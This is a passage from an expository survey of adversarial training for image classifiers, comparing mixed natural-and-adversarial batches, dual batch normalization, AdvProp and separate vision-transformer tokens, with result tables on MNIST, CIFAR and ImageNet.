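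The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. For single-step tests, Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted class instead of the true label.

They then found label leaking in the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues too. In the worst case, at ε = 0.3, it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than leaking prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below natural accuracy and nobody had noticed the leaking.

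Leaving out the natural images does not prevent this kind of failure. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 using only adversarial images, made with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8. It scored 90.3% on natural images, 95.1% under the attack from training and 0.0% under PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) describe a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, which may explain why earlier attempts at single-step adversarial training did not work. They started the single step from a random point and reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as training with PGD. But a random start does not always produce a robust network. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a network trained on MNIST with a random step followed by a gradient step had more than 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

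### Half-and-half batches against PGD

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether adversarial training lowers natural accuracy merely because it leaves out natural images. They compared adversarial-only training with training on batches that were half natural and half adversarial, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a residual network for CIFAR-10. They generated the adversarial images with PGD, which avoids label leaking and is much harder to defeat by gradient masking.

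The table gives the accuracies after adversarial-only training and the change, in percentage points, when half the training images were natural. Ordinary training gave a natural accuracy of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and norm | ε | Natural accuracy, adversarial-only | Robust accuracy, adversarial-only | Change in natural accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
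| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | +0.23 | −2.07 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | +1.80 | −0.41 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.41% | 97.70% | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 99.24% | 88.59% | +0.05 | −0.88 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2.5 | 97.79% | 63.73% | +1.33 | −3.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | +0.49 | −0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | +1.73 | −2.19 |
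| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | +5.15 | −4.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 91.77% | 84.70% | +0.27 | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 80/255 | 88.38% | 68.69% | +0.57 | −1.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 320/255 | 75.75% | 39.76% | +5.99 | −5.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in natural accuracy and the loss of robust accuracy from mixing both grow with the radius, in both norms. At 8/255, the network trained on mixed batches reached 84.72% natural and 37.56% robust accuracy. At 2/255, mixing made little difference to either figure. With 10,000 test images, a gap of 0.82 points in robust accuracy could be due to the choice of test images, but a gap of 4.37 points is too large to explain that way.

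The containment argument predicts roughly this pattern. Natural images are redundant if the network can bring its worst-case loss close to zero, and a larger ball makes that harder. After adversarial-only training on CIFAR-10, robust error rises from 30% at 2/255 to 58% at 8/255, so the two objectives can increasingly favour different networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, robust error is only 5%, and mixing did no harm.

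The MNIST results fit this pattern less well. In the ℓ∞ norm, mixing lowered robust accuracy by 2.07 points at ε = 0.2 but by only 0.41 at ε = 0.3, where it also restored almost all the natural accuracy that adversarial-only training had lost. MNIST may be unusually well suited to mixed training. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme undoes most changes of up to 0.3, as in Nakkiran's example. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this rounding makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does. A network that learned to do it would face little trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. That would not explain the larger loss at ε = 0.2, however. The table includes no repeated runs, so some of the irregularity may come from variation in how individual networks trained.

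Leaving out natural images explains only part of the natural accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, adversarial-only training lowered natural accuracy by 12.63 points, and half-and-half batches restored 5.15 of them. The remaining 7.48 points fit the view of Tsipras and colleagues that the conflict between natural and robust accuracy has a deeper cause than the choice of training images. Their two-feature theorem proves this for an artificial distribution.

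### How efficient was the exchange?

The containment argument's bound implies that exactly minimising an equal mix of the two error rates cannot lower robust accuracy by more than it raises natural accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks with the largest radii stay within this limit. At the four smaller radii, the loss exceeds the gain by 0.33 to 0.83 points, which is small enough to be sampling error in any one case.

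Two of the MNIST results are clearly outside the limit. At ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, the mixed-trained network gained 0.23 points of accuracy on natural images and lost 2.07 points on adversarial ones. Its two error rates averaged 5.0%, compared with 4.1% for the adversarial-only network. Mixed training therefore did worse even on the average it is meant to improve, as it also did at ε = 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

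Training minimises cross-entropy instead of the error rate, which could account for some of the difference. The comparison may also be flawed. If the batch size stayed the same, half-and-half batches contained half as many adversarial images, so the network received less training against the attack. Kurakin and colleagues' experiment certainly had this problem, since every natural image in their batches replaced an adversarial one. Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding natural images to an unchanged set of adversarial ones.

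*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent comparison that used AutoAttack as well as PGD. Its baselines included networks trained on the average of the natural and adversarial losses. The experiments used ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and two architectures, ResNet-18 and the wider WRN-32-10. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Each cell gives the accuracy after adversarial-only training, then after mixed training.

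| Dataset | Network | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.32% → 87.34% | 48.29% → 44.51% | 44.37% → 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | 87.32% → 89.27% | 49.01% → 48.95% | 46.11% → 44.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 60.10% → 60.87% | 28.22% → 22.64% | 23.87% → 19.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-32-10 | 57.74% → 63.75% | 29.07% → 26.11% | 25.64% → 22.98% |

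As in the older experiment, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, but the amounts varied considerably. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gained 0.77 points in natural accuracy and lost 4.70 under AutoAttack, while the wider network gained 6.01 and lost 2.66. The wider network also had a better trade-off on CIFAR-10. Extra capacity may help a network fit both natural and adversarial images, although the wider networks were only slightly more robust to begin with.

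The results of Wang and colleagues also differ greatly from those of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who used the same α and ε on CIFAR-10 and saw accuracy collapse to 7.03% under AutoAttack. The proportion of natural images is evidently not enough to predict the outcome.

Researchers still routinely use mixed losses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes small artificial models trained with α = 0.5 to balance natural and robust accuracy. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) perturbs only selected images in each batch and includes a weighted natural loss on the whole batch to preserve natural accuracy and stabilise training.

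### Few training images and many

Early results differ on whether adversarial images help or harm natural accuracy. Training on them raised natural accuracy for Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, whereas Kurakin and colleagues lost 0.8 points on ImageNet with their standard mix (0.6 with a deeper network). Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial images act as a regularizer, which helps on a small dataset because overfitting is the main source of error. On ImageNet, even good networks made many errors on the training images themselves, and a regularizer can add more errors on those images than it prevents on new ones.

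Tsipras and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes. With few training images, adversarial training gave higher accuracy on natural images than ordinary training did. The benefit was clearest on MNIST. As the training set grew, this advantage shrank, and the adversarially trained networks eventually fell behind. The results were similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

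Their linear analysis suggests a reason. In a small sample, a pixel unrelated to the label will still correlate with it by chance. This correlation is typically about 1/√N for N images, or 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000. Ordinary training uses even weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training discards them, as in the example of the fives and sevens. When there are few images, many of the discarded correlations arose by chance, and discarding them improves accuracy on new images. With more images, a larger share of them are real, and discarding them makes the classifier less accurate.

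These experiments compared adversarial-only training with ordinary training and did not include mixed batches. Still, they suggest that adding natural images helps less where adversarial training already improves natural accuracy. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial-only training gave slightly higher natural accuracy than ordinary training in two settings, ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. In both, adding natural images to adversarial training changed natural accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

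## ImageNet 2019: robust accuracy rises when natural images are removed

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) isolated the effect of natural images by removing them from the training of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and leaving the adversarial images unchanged. They started with the equal mix of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which each batch contains every adversarial image together with its natural original, and removed the originals 20% at a time. The network's accuracy under attack was 20.9% with all of the originals and 39.2% with none.

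The attack was a targeted form of PGD, which picked one of the 1,000 classes at random and changed the image to make the network predict that class, rather than simply raising the loss for the correct label. It could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, twice the largest ℓ∞ radius that Tsipras and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. During training, the attack took 30 steps of one level each, starting from the natural image one time in five and otherwise from a random point within that limit. In the main test, it always started from a random point and took 2,000 steps.

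A random target makes the attack easier to resist. A small change to an image may shift the model's prediction from one dog breed to a similar one, but a random target is more often an unrelated class, such as a teapot. The accuracies below are therefore loose upper bounds on robust accuracy and are not comparable with results for untargeted attacks.

| Natural images per 100 adversarial | Natural accuracy | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
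|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| 80 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| 60 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Removing 40% of the natural images lowered robust accuracy against the 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 15.3%, and natural accuracy fell as well. Robust accuracy rose only when more natural images were removed. Xie and Yuille give one result per setting, so the dip may come from variation between training runs.

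Removing all the natural images lowered natural accuracy by 15.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points. For an equal mix, the containment argument would allow including natural images to lower robust accuracy by up to 15.7 points, which is only 2.6 points less than the observed difference. So judging by size alone, most of the 18.3 points could be an ordinary trade-off between natural and robust accuracy.

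### Why the number of attack steps matters

The network trained on the full mix has higher robust accuracy than the one trained without natural images against attacks of 10 steps (56.2% to 52.5%) and 20 steps (53.0% to 50.0%). By 100 steps it has fallen behind, and at 2,000 steps its accuracy is little more than half the other network's. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would have concluded that natural images improve both clean and robust accuracy.

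Between 500 and 2,000 PGD steps, the accuracy of the adversarial-only network fell by 0.4 points, while that of the fully mixed network fell by 5.7. With only 20 natural images per 100 adversarial ones, the drop was 2.5 points. The adversarial-only network's small drop suggests that PGD has found nearly all the errors it will find, although another kind of attack might find more. The larger drops mean that the ball contains misclassified points that PGD needs hundreds of steps to reach, and more steps would probably uncover others. The fully mixed network's 20.9% accuracy is therefore likely an overestimate, and the natural images probably reduce robust accuracy by more than 18.3 points.

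Mixed training also depended far more on the strength of the training attack. Xie and Yuille repeated the training with fewer attack steps, using larger step sizes of two and four levels for the two shortest attacks. They tested all the networks in this table against the same 2,000-step attack.

| Attack steps in training | Adversarial-only | Full mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% |
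| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% |

The mixed network trained on a five-step attack had 41.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack but only 0.2% under a 100-step attack. This failure resembles that of classifiers trained on a fixed attack in the two-feature model. But the adversarial-only network trained on the same weak attack kept most of its robustness, so the weak attack alone does not explain the failure, and the natural images must have contributed to it.

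### Two domains in one batch

Xie and Yuille's explanation is that natural and adversarial images come from different domains, meaning distributions with different statistics. The images look alike to a person, but Xie and Yuille cite earlier findings that adversarial images produce noisier activations in a network and that a classifier can learn to tell them apart from natural ones. They argue that when a batch contains both domains, its joint mean and variance are hard to estimate and the network fails to learn one representation that suits both.

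In the earlier example of two perturbed and two natural images normalized together, the perturbed values average −0.89 and the natural ones 0.89, and each pair has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce, and the layer applies the same learned scale and offset to both. The problem, if there is one, is that the batch average describes neither kind of image. The phrase "hard to estimate" is perhaps misleading, since averaging over a large batch is easy.

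The hypothesis could also explain the milder results elsewhere. Xie and Yuille found that networks given mixed training on ImageNet withstood strong attacks when ε was reduced to 8, and they note that others had found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that the gap between the domains is smaller when the perturbations are smaller and the images simpler. However, the containment argument predicts the same pattern without relying on normalization. CIFAR-10 is also not a reliable exception, because the accuracy of one mixed-trained network there collapsed under AutoAttack.

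### Separate normalization layers

If computing normalization statistics jointly over natural and adversarial images lowers robust accuracy, computing them separately should restore it. Xie and Yuille tested this with dual batch normalization, which they call mixture batch normalization. Each natural batch and its adversarial counterpart pass through separate sets of normalization layers, each with its own means, variances, and learned scales and offsets. Both losses train the shared convolutional filters, which make up nearly all of the network.

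They also tried group normalization, which computes the mean and variance from groups of activations within a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect the result. The table compares both methods with the earlier networks.

| Training | Layers used in the test | Natural accuracy | 500 attack steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | shared batch normalization | 78.9% | – | – |
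| Adversarial-only | shared batch normalization | 62.3% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Full mix | shared batch normalization | 78.0% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Full mix | dual, adversarial layers | 64.4% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| Full mix | dual, natural layers | 79.3% | – | – |
| Full mix | group normalization | 67.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% |

Using the adversarial layers, the network was almost as robust as one trained without natural images, and its accuracy similarly levelled off as the number of attack steps increased. Using the natural layers, it was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. By comparison, adding adversarial logit pairing to the mixed loss had raised robust accuracy with shared layers only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

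This is good evidence that natural images do not have to ruin the shared filters. It is weaker evidence for the two-domain hypothesis, because dual batch normalization separates the learned scales and offsets as well as the statistics, and either change could be responsible. Xie and Yuille compared the stored means and variances of the two sets of layers in 20 randomly chosen channels and found clear differences, with larger values in the adversarial layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later disputed that these differences come from the images, but the hypothesis has remained in use. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which describes a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the distinct distributions of natural and adversarial images as a reason why batch normalization works less well in adversarial settings.

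The group normalization result is more impressive in one respect, because it comes from a single classifier with a single set of layers. Compared with adversarial-only training, that classifier gained 5.2 points of natural accuracy and lost 0.2 points under attack. But the adversarial-only network used batch normalization, so the comparison does not isolate how the natural images affected robust accuracy. That would require a group-normalized network trained only on adversarial images. The robustness is also in doubt, because Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, failed to reproduce it under an untargeted attack.

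Xie and Yuille also froze the filters of the adversarial-only network and retrained only its normalization layers on natural images for a few epochs (passes through the training set). Natural accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained only the normalization layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0%. Adversarially trained filters can therefore work fairly well on natural images, but retraining the normalization layers cannot make ordinary filters robust.

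Batch normalization also reduced robustness somewhat when there were no natural images in the batch, so mixing the two kinds of image is only part of the problem. At the end of adversarial-only training, the batch variances in some channels still differed from the stored averages that the layers use in testing. Using the stored averages for the last 10 epochs raised accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2%, and from 38.3% to 39.9% for the adversarial layers of the dual network.

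With this change in place, Xie and Yuille trained deeper networks on adversarial images alone. Accuracy under attack rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. Even the deepest network misclassified more than half of the attacked images, so its worst-case loss was far from zero, the level at which natural images become redundant.

### Two good figures that do not belong to one classifier

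The 79.3% and the 38.3% come from the same filters but different normalization layers. Anyone using the network has to choose which set of layers to apply to each image without knowing whether the image has been attacked. Xie and Yuille acknowledge this and report results for each set separately. Always using the adversarial layers gives a natural accuracy of 64.4%, nearly 15 points below the 79.3% for the natural layers.

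Two separate networks would offer much the same choice between natural and robust accuracy. Xie and Yuille's ordinary network has a natural accuracy of 78.9%, and their adversarial-only network has 39.2% accuracy under attack. Dual batch normalization saves memory by combining these networks into one set of filters with very little loss of accuracy, but it does not produce a classifier that has both accuracies at once.

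Xie and Yuille do not report accuracy under attack through the natural layers, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured it in a similar dual network they trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. With its natural layers, the network had 94.18% natural accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and about 23% with its adversarial layers.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, point out that choosing the layers by hand requires knowing beforehand whether the image is adversarial. They use four sets of layers, one for natural images and one each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A small sub-network at each layer instead estimates which kind of input it has received and weights the four outputs accordingly. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses a similar method for video,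 with a detector that recognises natural clips and two kinds of attack.

But an attacker who knows about the selector can attack it too. The perturbation then has to make the image pass for natural and make the natural layers misclassify it. Those layers have almost no robustness, so fooling them is easy, and the security of the whole system depends on the selector. A selector that is reliable throughout the norm ball is itself a robust classifier, so building one requires solving the original problem.

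Rebuffi and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging the two sets of separate parameters into a single classifier. Changing the weights in the average moves the classifier smoothly between high natural accuracy and high robust accuracy. The user no longer has to identify attacked images but again has to trade natural accuracy against robust accuracy.

### AdvProp: adversarial images for natural accuracy

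Xie and Yuille took the idea of separate normalization layers from AdvProp, which uses them to raise accuracy on natural images rather than robust accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp and treated adversarial images as data augmentation, extra training material that reduces overfitting. For each natural batch, AdvProp creates an adversarial batch by attacking the network through an auxiliary set of normalization layers. It then trains on the adversarial batch through those layers and on the natural batch through the main ones. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers.

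AdvProp produced modest but consistent gains in natural accuracy on ImageNet. It raised the accuracy of B7, a model in the EfficientNet family of image classifiers, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The larger B8 improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the highest ImageNet accuracy anyone had reached without extra data. AdvProp also raised ResNet-152's accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas mixed training with shared layers lowered it by 2.0 points.

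Separate layers helped small networks most. They added 0.9 points to the natural accuracy of the smallest EfficientNet, B0, compared with mixed training through shared layers, but only 0.1 to that of B7. With shared layers, B7 had already gained 0.6 points over ordinary training. Xie and colleagues infer that larger networks can learn a common representation of both domains. They also point to their weak attacks, which mostly used a radius of one to four levels (earlier work on ImageNet used 16) and at most five steps.

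AdvProp also cut B7's error on a set of corrupted photographs from 59.4% to 52.9%, on a standard scale, and raised its accuracy on a set of hard natural photographs from 37.7% to 44.7%. Researchers often call such improvements robustness, but robust accuracy in a norm ball depends on the worst image an attacker can find in each ball for the particular network. A network can do well on any number of fixed test sets and still misclassify the images an attacker finds.

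Xie and colleagues neither claim robustness to attack nor report accuracy under attack. In one experiment they removed the projection step, so the training images no longer had to stay inside a norm ball, and B7 reached 85.3%. AdvProp also discards the normalization layers trained on adversarial images and keeps those trained only on natural images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a similar choice in a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, trained on both kinds of image with separate normalization scales and offsets. With the natural parameters, it had 83.63% natural accuracy on ImageNet and 0% accuracy under 40 steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 4/255.

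## Is batch normalization to blame? The later experiments

Xie and Yuille credited dual batch normalization's separate means and variances with restoring robustness on ImageNet, but the method also separates the learned scales and offsets. Rebuffi and colleagues tested each change on its own and found that separate scales and offsets were enough.

### Separate scales and offsets on ImageNet

Several versions of ResNet-50 were trained on a mix of natural and adversarial images, with untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255. When the two kinds of image shared all their batch normalization parameters, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. With dual batch normalization, it stayed above 34%. Another version shared means and variances between the two kinds of image but learned separate scales and offsets for each, and its robust accuracy matched that of dual batch normalization.

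Rebuffi and colleagues then replaced batch normalization with group normalization or layer normalization, both of which compute their statistics within a single image. With shared scales and offsets, the networks' robust accuracy still fluctuated during training and ended near zero, which suggests that the joint batch average was not the problem. With separate scales and offsets, robust accuracy again matched that of dual batch normalization.

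The version with joint means and variances always normalized adversarial images with stored averages, never with the statistics of the current batch. This choice may have contributed to the recovery, since Xie and Yuille had gained three points of robust accuracy in adversarial-only training by using stored averages for the last ten epochs. It doesn't affect the results for group and layer normalization, because neither method uses batch statistics.

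### The conflict over group normalization

Xie and Yuille had reported 39.0% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack for a mixed-trained network with group normalization and a single set of parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues found a failure using an untargeted attack. They attribute the disagreement to Xie and Yuille's targeted attack, which they argue was too weak to reveal this failure.

This is plausible, but they did not run an untargeted attack on the older network or a targeted attack on their own networks. The newer experiments also used a radius only a quarter as large, which should have made robustness easier to achieve, but their training attack took two steps instead of 30. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to five, their mixed network with shared batch normalization lost all its robustness, while their adversarial-only network lost 3.3 points. The short training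 attack could therefore have caused some or all of the collapse in the newer networks.

An observation in the appendix of Rebuffi and colleagues' paper supports this reading. A vision transformer they trained on the same mixed loss, with all parameters shared, also lost its robustness. They describe the failure as a form of catastrophic overfitting, Wong and Rice's name for the collapse of networks trained on single-step attacks. In both cases, some first-layer filters had degenerated.

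### Two tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. The tokens exchange information through a series of layers. ViT-B16, the version that Rebuffi and colleagues used, has 86 million parameters. One of its tokens, the classification token, does not come from the image. Training sets its 768 values, which are the same for every image. In this version, the final classifier averages the other tokens and ignores the classification token. The classification token can therefore affect the prediction only by influencing the image tokens.

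Rebuffi and colleagues trained two classification tokens, one for natural images and one for adversarial images, and shared everything else. At test time, the choice of token puts the network in a natural or robust mode. They compared this with separating other small parts of the network: the patch embedding (the layer that turns patches into tokens), the encodings of patch position, and the scales and offsets of layer normalization. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet, with α = 0.5 for mixed training and a 40-step PGD attack at test time.

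| Training | Parameters kept separate | Natural accuracy, natural mode | Natural accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 82.64% | – | – |
| Adversarial-only | – | – | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Mixed | patch embedding (591,000) | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
| Mixed | position values (151,000) | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| Mixed | scales and offsets (38,000) | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
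| Mixed | classification token (768) | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

With no separate parameters, the mixed-trained network had 82.37% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adding a second token raised robust accuracy to nearly 50%, with fewer than one extra parameter per 100,000. It hardly mattered which part of the network was separate or how many parameters it contained. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change has such a large effect.

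Even with separate tokens, training on natural images reduced robust accuracy. In robust mode, the network's robust accuracy was 6.3 points lower than the adversarial-only network's, and its natural accuracy was only 0.8 points higher. Lowering α to 0.4 helped in both modes, giving 83.76% natural accuracy in natural mode and 52.19% robust accuracy in robust mode. A combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack reduced that robust accuracy to 49.55%, and the adversarial-only network's to 54.15%. These drops of two to three points suggest that PGD had not greatly overestimated the robustness of either network.

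The separate tokens did not make the network robust when the training attack was too weak. Robust accuracy was 0.00%, even in robust mode, after training with either of two single-step methods. It was 49.87% with a two-step attack and 50.27% with a five-step attack.

#### Averaging the tokens

To turn the two modes into a single classifier, Rebuffi and colleagues give every image the same weighted average of the two tokens,

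t = w · t_natural + (1 − w) · t_adversarial.

For the network trained with α = 0.4, natural accuracy rises from 78.25% at w = 0 to 81.49% at w = 0.5 and 83.76% at w = 1. Robust accuracy falls smoothly from 52.19% at w = 0 to almost zero as w increases. The best compromises between the two accuracies come from giving more weight to the adversarial token.

Averaging the tokens works because the two modes share nearly all their weights. Rebuffi and colleagues also averaged all the weights of two separately trained transformers. When the ordinary transformer contributed only 10% of the average, natural accuracy was 28.72% and robust accuracy was 8.56%. When the two contributed equally, natural accuracy was 0.14%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Running the two-token network in both modes and averaging the predicted probabilities gave a somewhat better trade-off between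 natural and robust accuracy than averaging the tokens, but doubled the computation.

### Taking the layers apart on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to a case that Rebuffi and colleagues had left out, in which the statistics are separate but the scales and offsets are shared. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and a ten-step PGD attack. The second column of the table shows which layers, or which part of them, they used in the test.

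| What is separate | Used in the test | ε | Natural accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | shared layers | 8/255 | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| both | adversarial layers | 8/255 | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| scales and offsets | adversarial scales and offsets | 8/255 | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| statistics | adversarial statistics | 8/255 | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
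| statistics | natural statistics | 8/255 | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |
| nothing | shared layers | 16/255 | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| both | adversarial layers | 16/255 | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% |
| scales and offsets | adversarial scales and offsets | 16/255 | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
| statistics | adversarial statistics | 16/255 | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |
| statistics | natural statistics | 16/255 | 86.35% | 1.08% | 0.00% |

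At 16/255, separate scales and offsets recovered all the robustness of dual batch normalization, while separate statistics recovered less than half. This agrees with the result of Rebuffi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the statistics matter less than the scales and offsets, and they say their work refutes the earlier explanation.

That claim is too strong for the smaller radius, 8/255, where either kind of separation was nearly sufficient. Separate statistics alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to about 43%, only 1.7 points less than separate scales and offsets did. With the natural statistics, the network also had 89.22% natural accuracy, so it beat the fully shared network on both measures as a single classifier, with no need to determine whether an image had been attacked.

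Zhang and colleagues plot the PGD accuracy of an adversarial-only network during training but don't report its AutoAttack accuracy, so judging how much robustness the adversarial layers lost requires a comparison with a network from another paper. Wang, Mo and colleagues' adversarial-only ResNet-18 had 44.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarial layers had a slightly higher accuracy, 46.19%, so dual batch normalization seems to have prevented most or all of the loss of robust accuracy at 8/255. However, differences in training could easily account for a gap of two points in either direction.

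### Exchanging the statistics

If adversarial images need their own statistics, normalizing them with those of natural images should reduce robustness. Zhang and colleagues first tested this in adversarial-only training. They passed natural images through the network only to compute the means and variances, and updated the weights using only the adversarial images. Robustness was about the same as with the usual statistics.

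Zhang and colleagues repeated the exchange in mixed training at 16/255, normalizing adversarial images with natural statistics and natural images with adversarial ones. Each kind of image kept its own scales and offsets. The network scored 59.56% on natural images and 22.40% under AutoAttack, close to the result when each kind of image used its own statistics. Adversarial images can evidently train well with statistics from either source. It would be odd if only a blend of the two were harmful, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the blend was the problem.

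Zhang and colleagues also exchanged statistics after training, and found that natural statistics preserved robust accuracy if they were computed with the adversarial scales and offsets. They first took the finished dual network at 8/255, kept its adversarial scales and offsets, and replaced the stored adversarial statistics with the stored natural ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.19% to 9.16%. But the stored natural statistics had been computed with different scales and offsets, which change the activations that every later layer receives. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics by running natural images through the adversarial scales and offsets, accuracy was 46.55%. With the natural scales and offsets, accuracy was zero or close to it whichever statistics they used.

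The same point undermines one piece of evidence for the two-domain hypothesis, Xie and Yuille's finding that the natural and adversarial layers stored different statistics. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the differences, but the differences almost disappeared when they computed both sets of statistics with the same scales and offsets. Most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of image had therefore come from the network's parameters.

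They also compared adversarial images with images containing random noise of up to 16 levels. In a normally trained network, both shifted the means and variances of the activations by similar amounts. But the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much a perturbation lowers accuracy.

### Two tasks in place of two domains

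Zhang and colleagues propose that the conflict arises because mixed training combines two tasks, classifying natural images accurately and classifying all the images in each ball correctly. The same features do not serve both tasks equally well, so a network benefits from a few parameters that can adapt to each. If they are right, it should not matter much whether those parameters are in the normalization layers, and the results with separate tokens fit this.

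A further test used a ResNet-18 with shared batch normalization and two final layers, one for natural images and one for adversarial images. At 16/255, the network with the adversarial final layer had 60.72% natural accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The fully shared network had only 0.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, so separating the last layer restored much of the robustness, although less than dual batch normalization did.

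They also kept a single set of parameters throughout and added a penalty to the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for a natural image and for its adversarial copy. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Natural accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%. This is strong evidence against blaming the joint statistics alone, because the network still used them and was as robust as the dual network.

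*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) independently supports the two-task hypothesis. It reports conflicts between the gradients of the natural and adversarial losses on artificial data and on both CIFAR datasets. When two gradients point in opposing directions, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other.

Separate normalization can still help a network that has not collapsed. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) combined the natural and adversarial losses with a penalty on the distance between the network's representations of each natural image and its attacked copy. With shared batch normalization, a ResNet-18 reached 82.93% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.50% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Separate layers raised these to 84.35% and 47.96%. In the wider WRN-34-10, they raised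 accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31%. With separate layers, natural and robust accuracy were both measured using only the adversarial layers, so they describe the same classifier.

Waseda and colleagues attribute the improvement to no longer mixing two distributions in shared layers. However, their separate layers also have separate scales and offsets, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from that of Zhang and colleagues.

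### Networks without batch normalization

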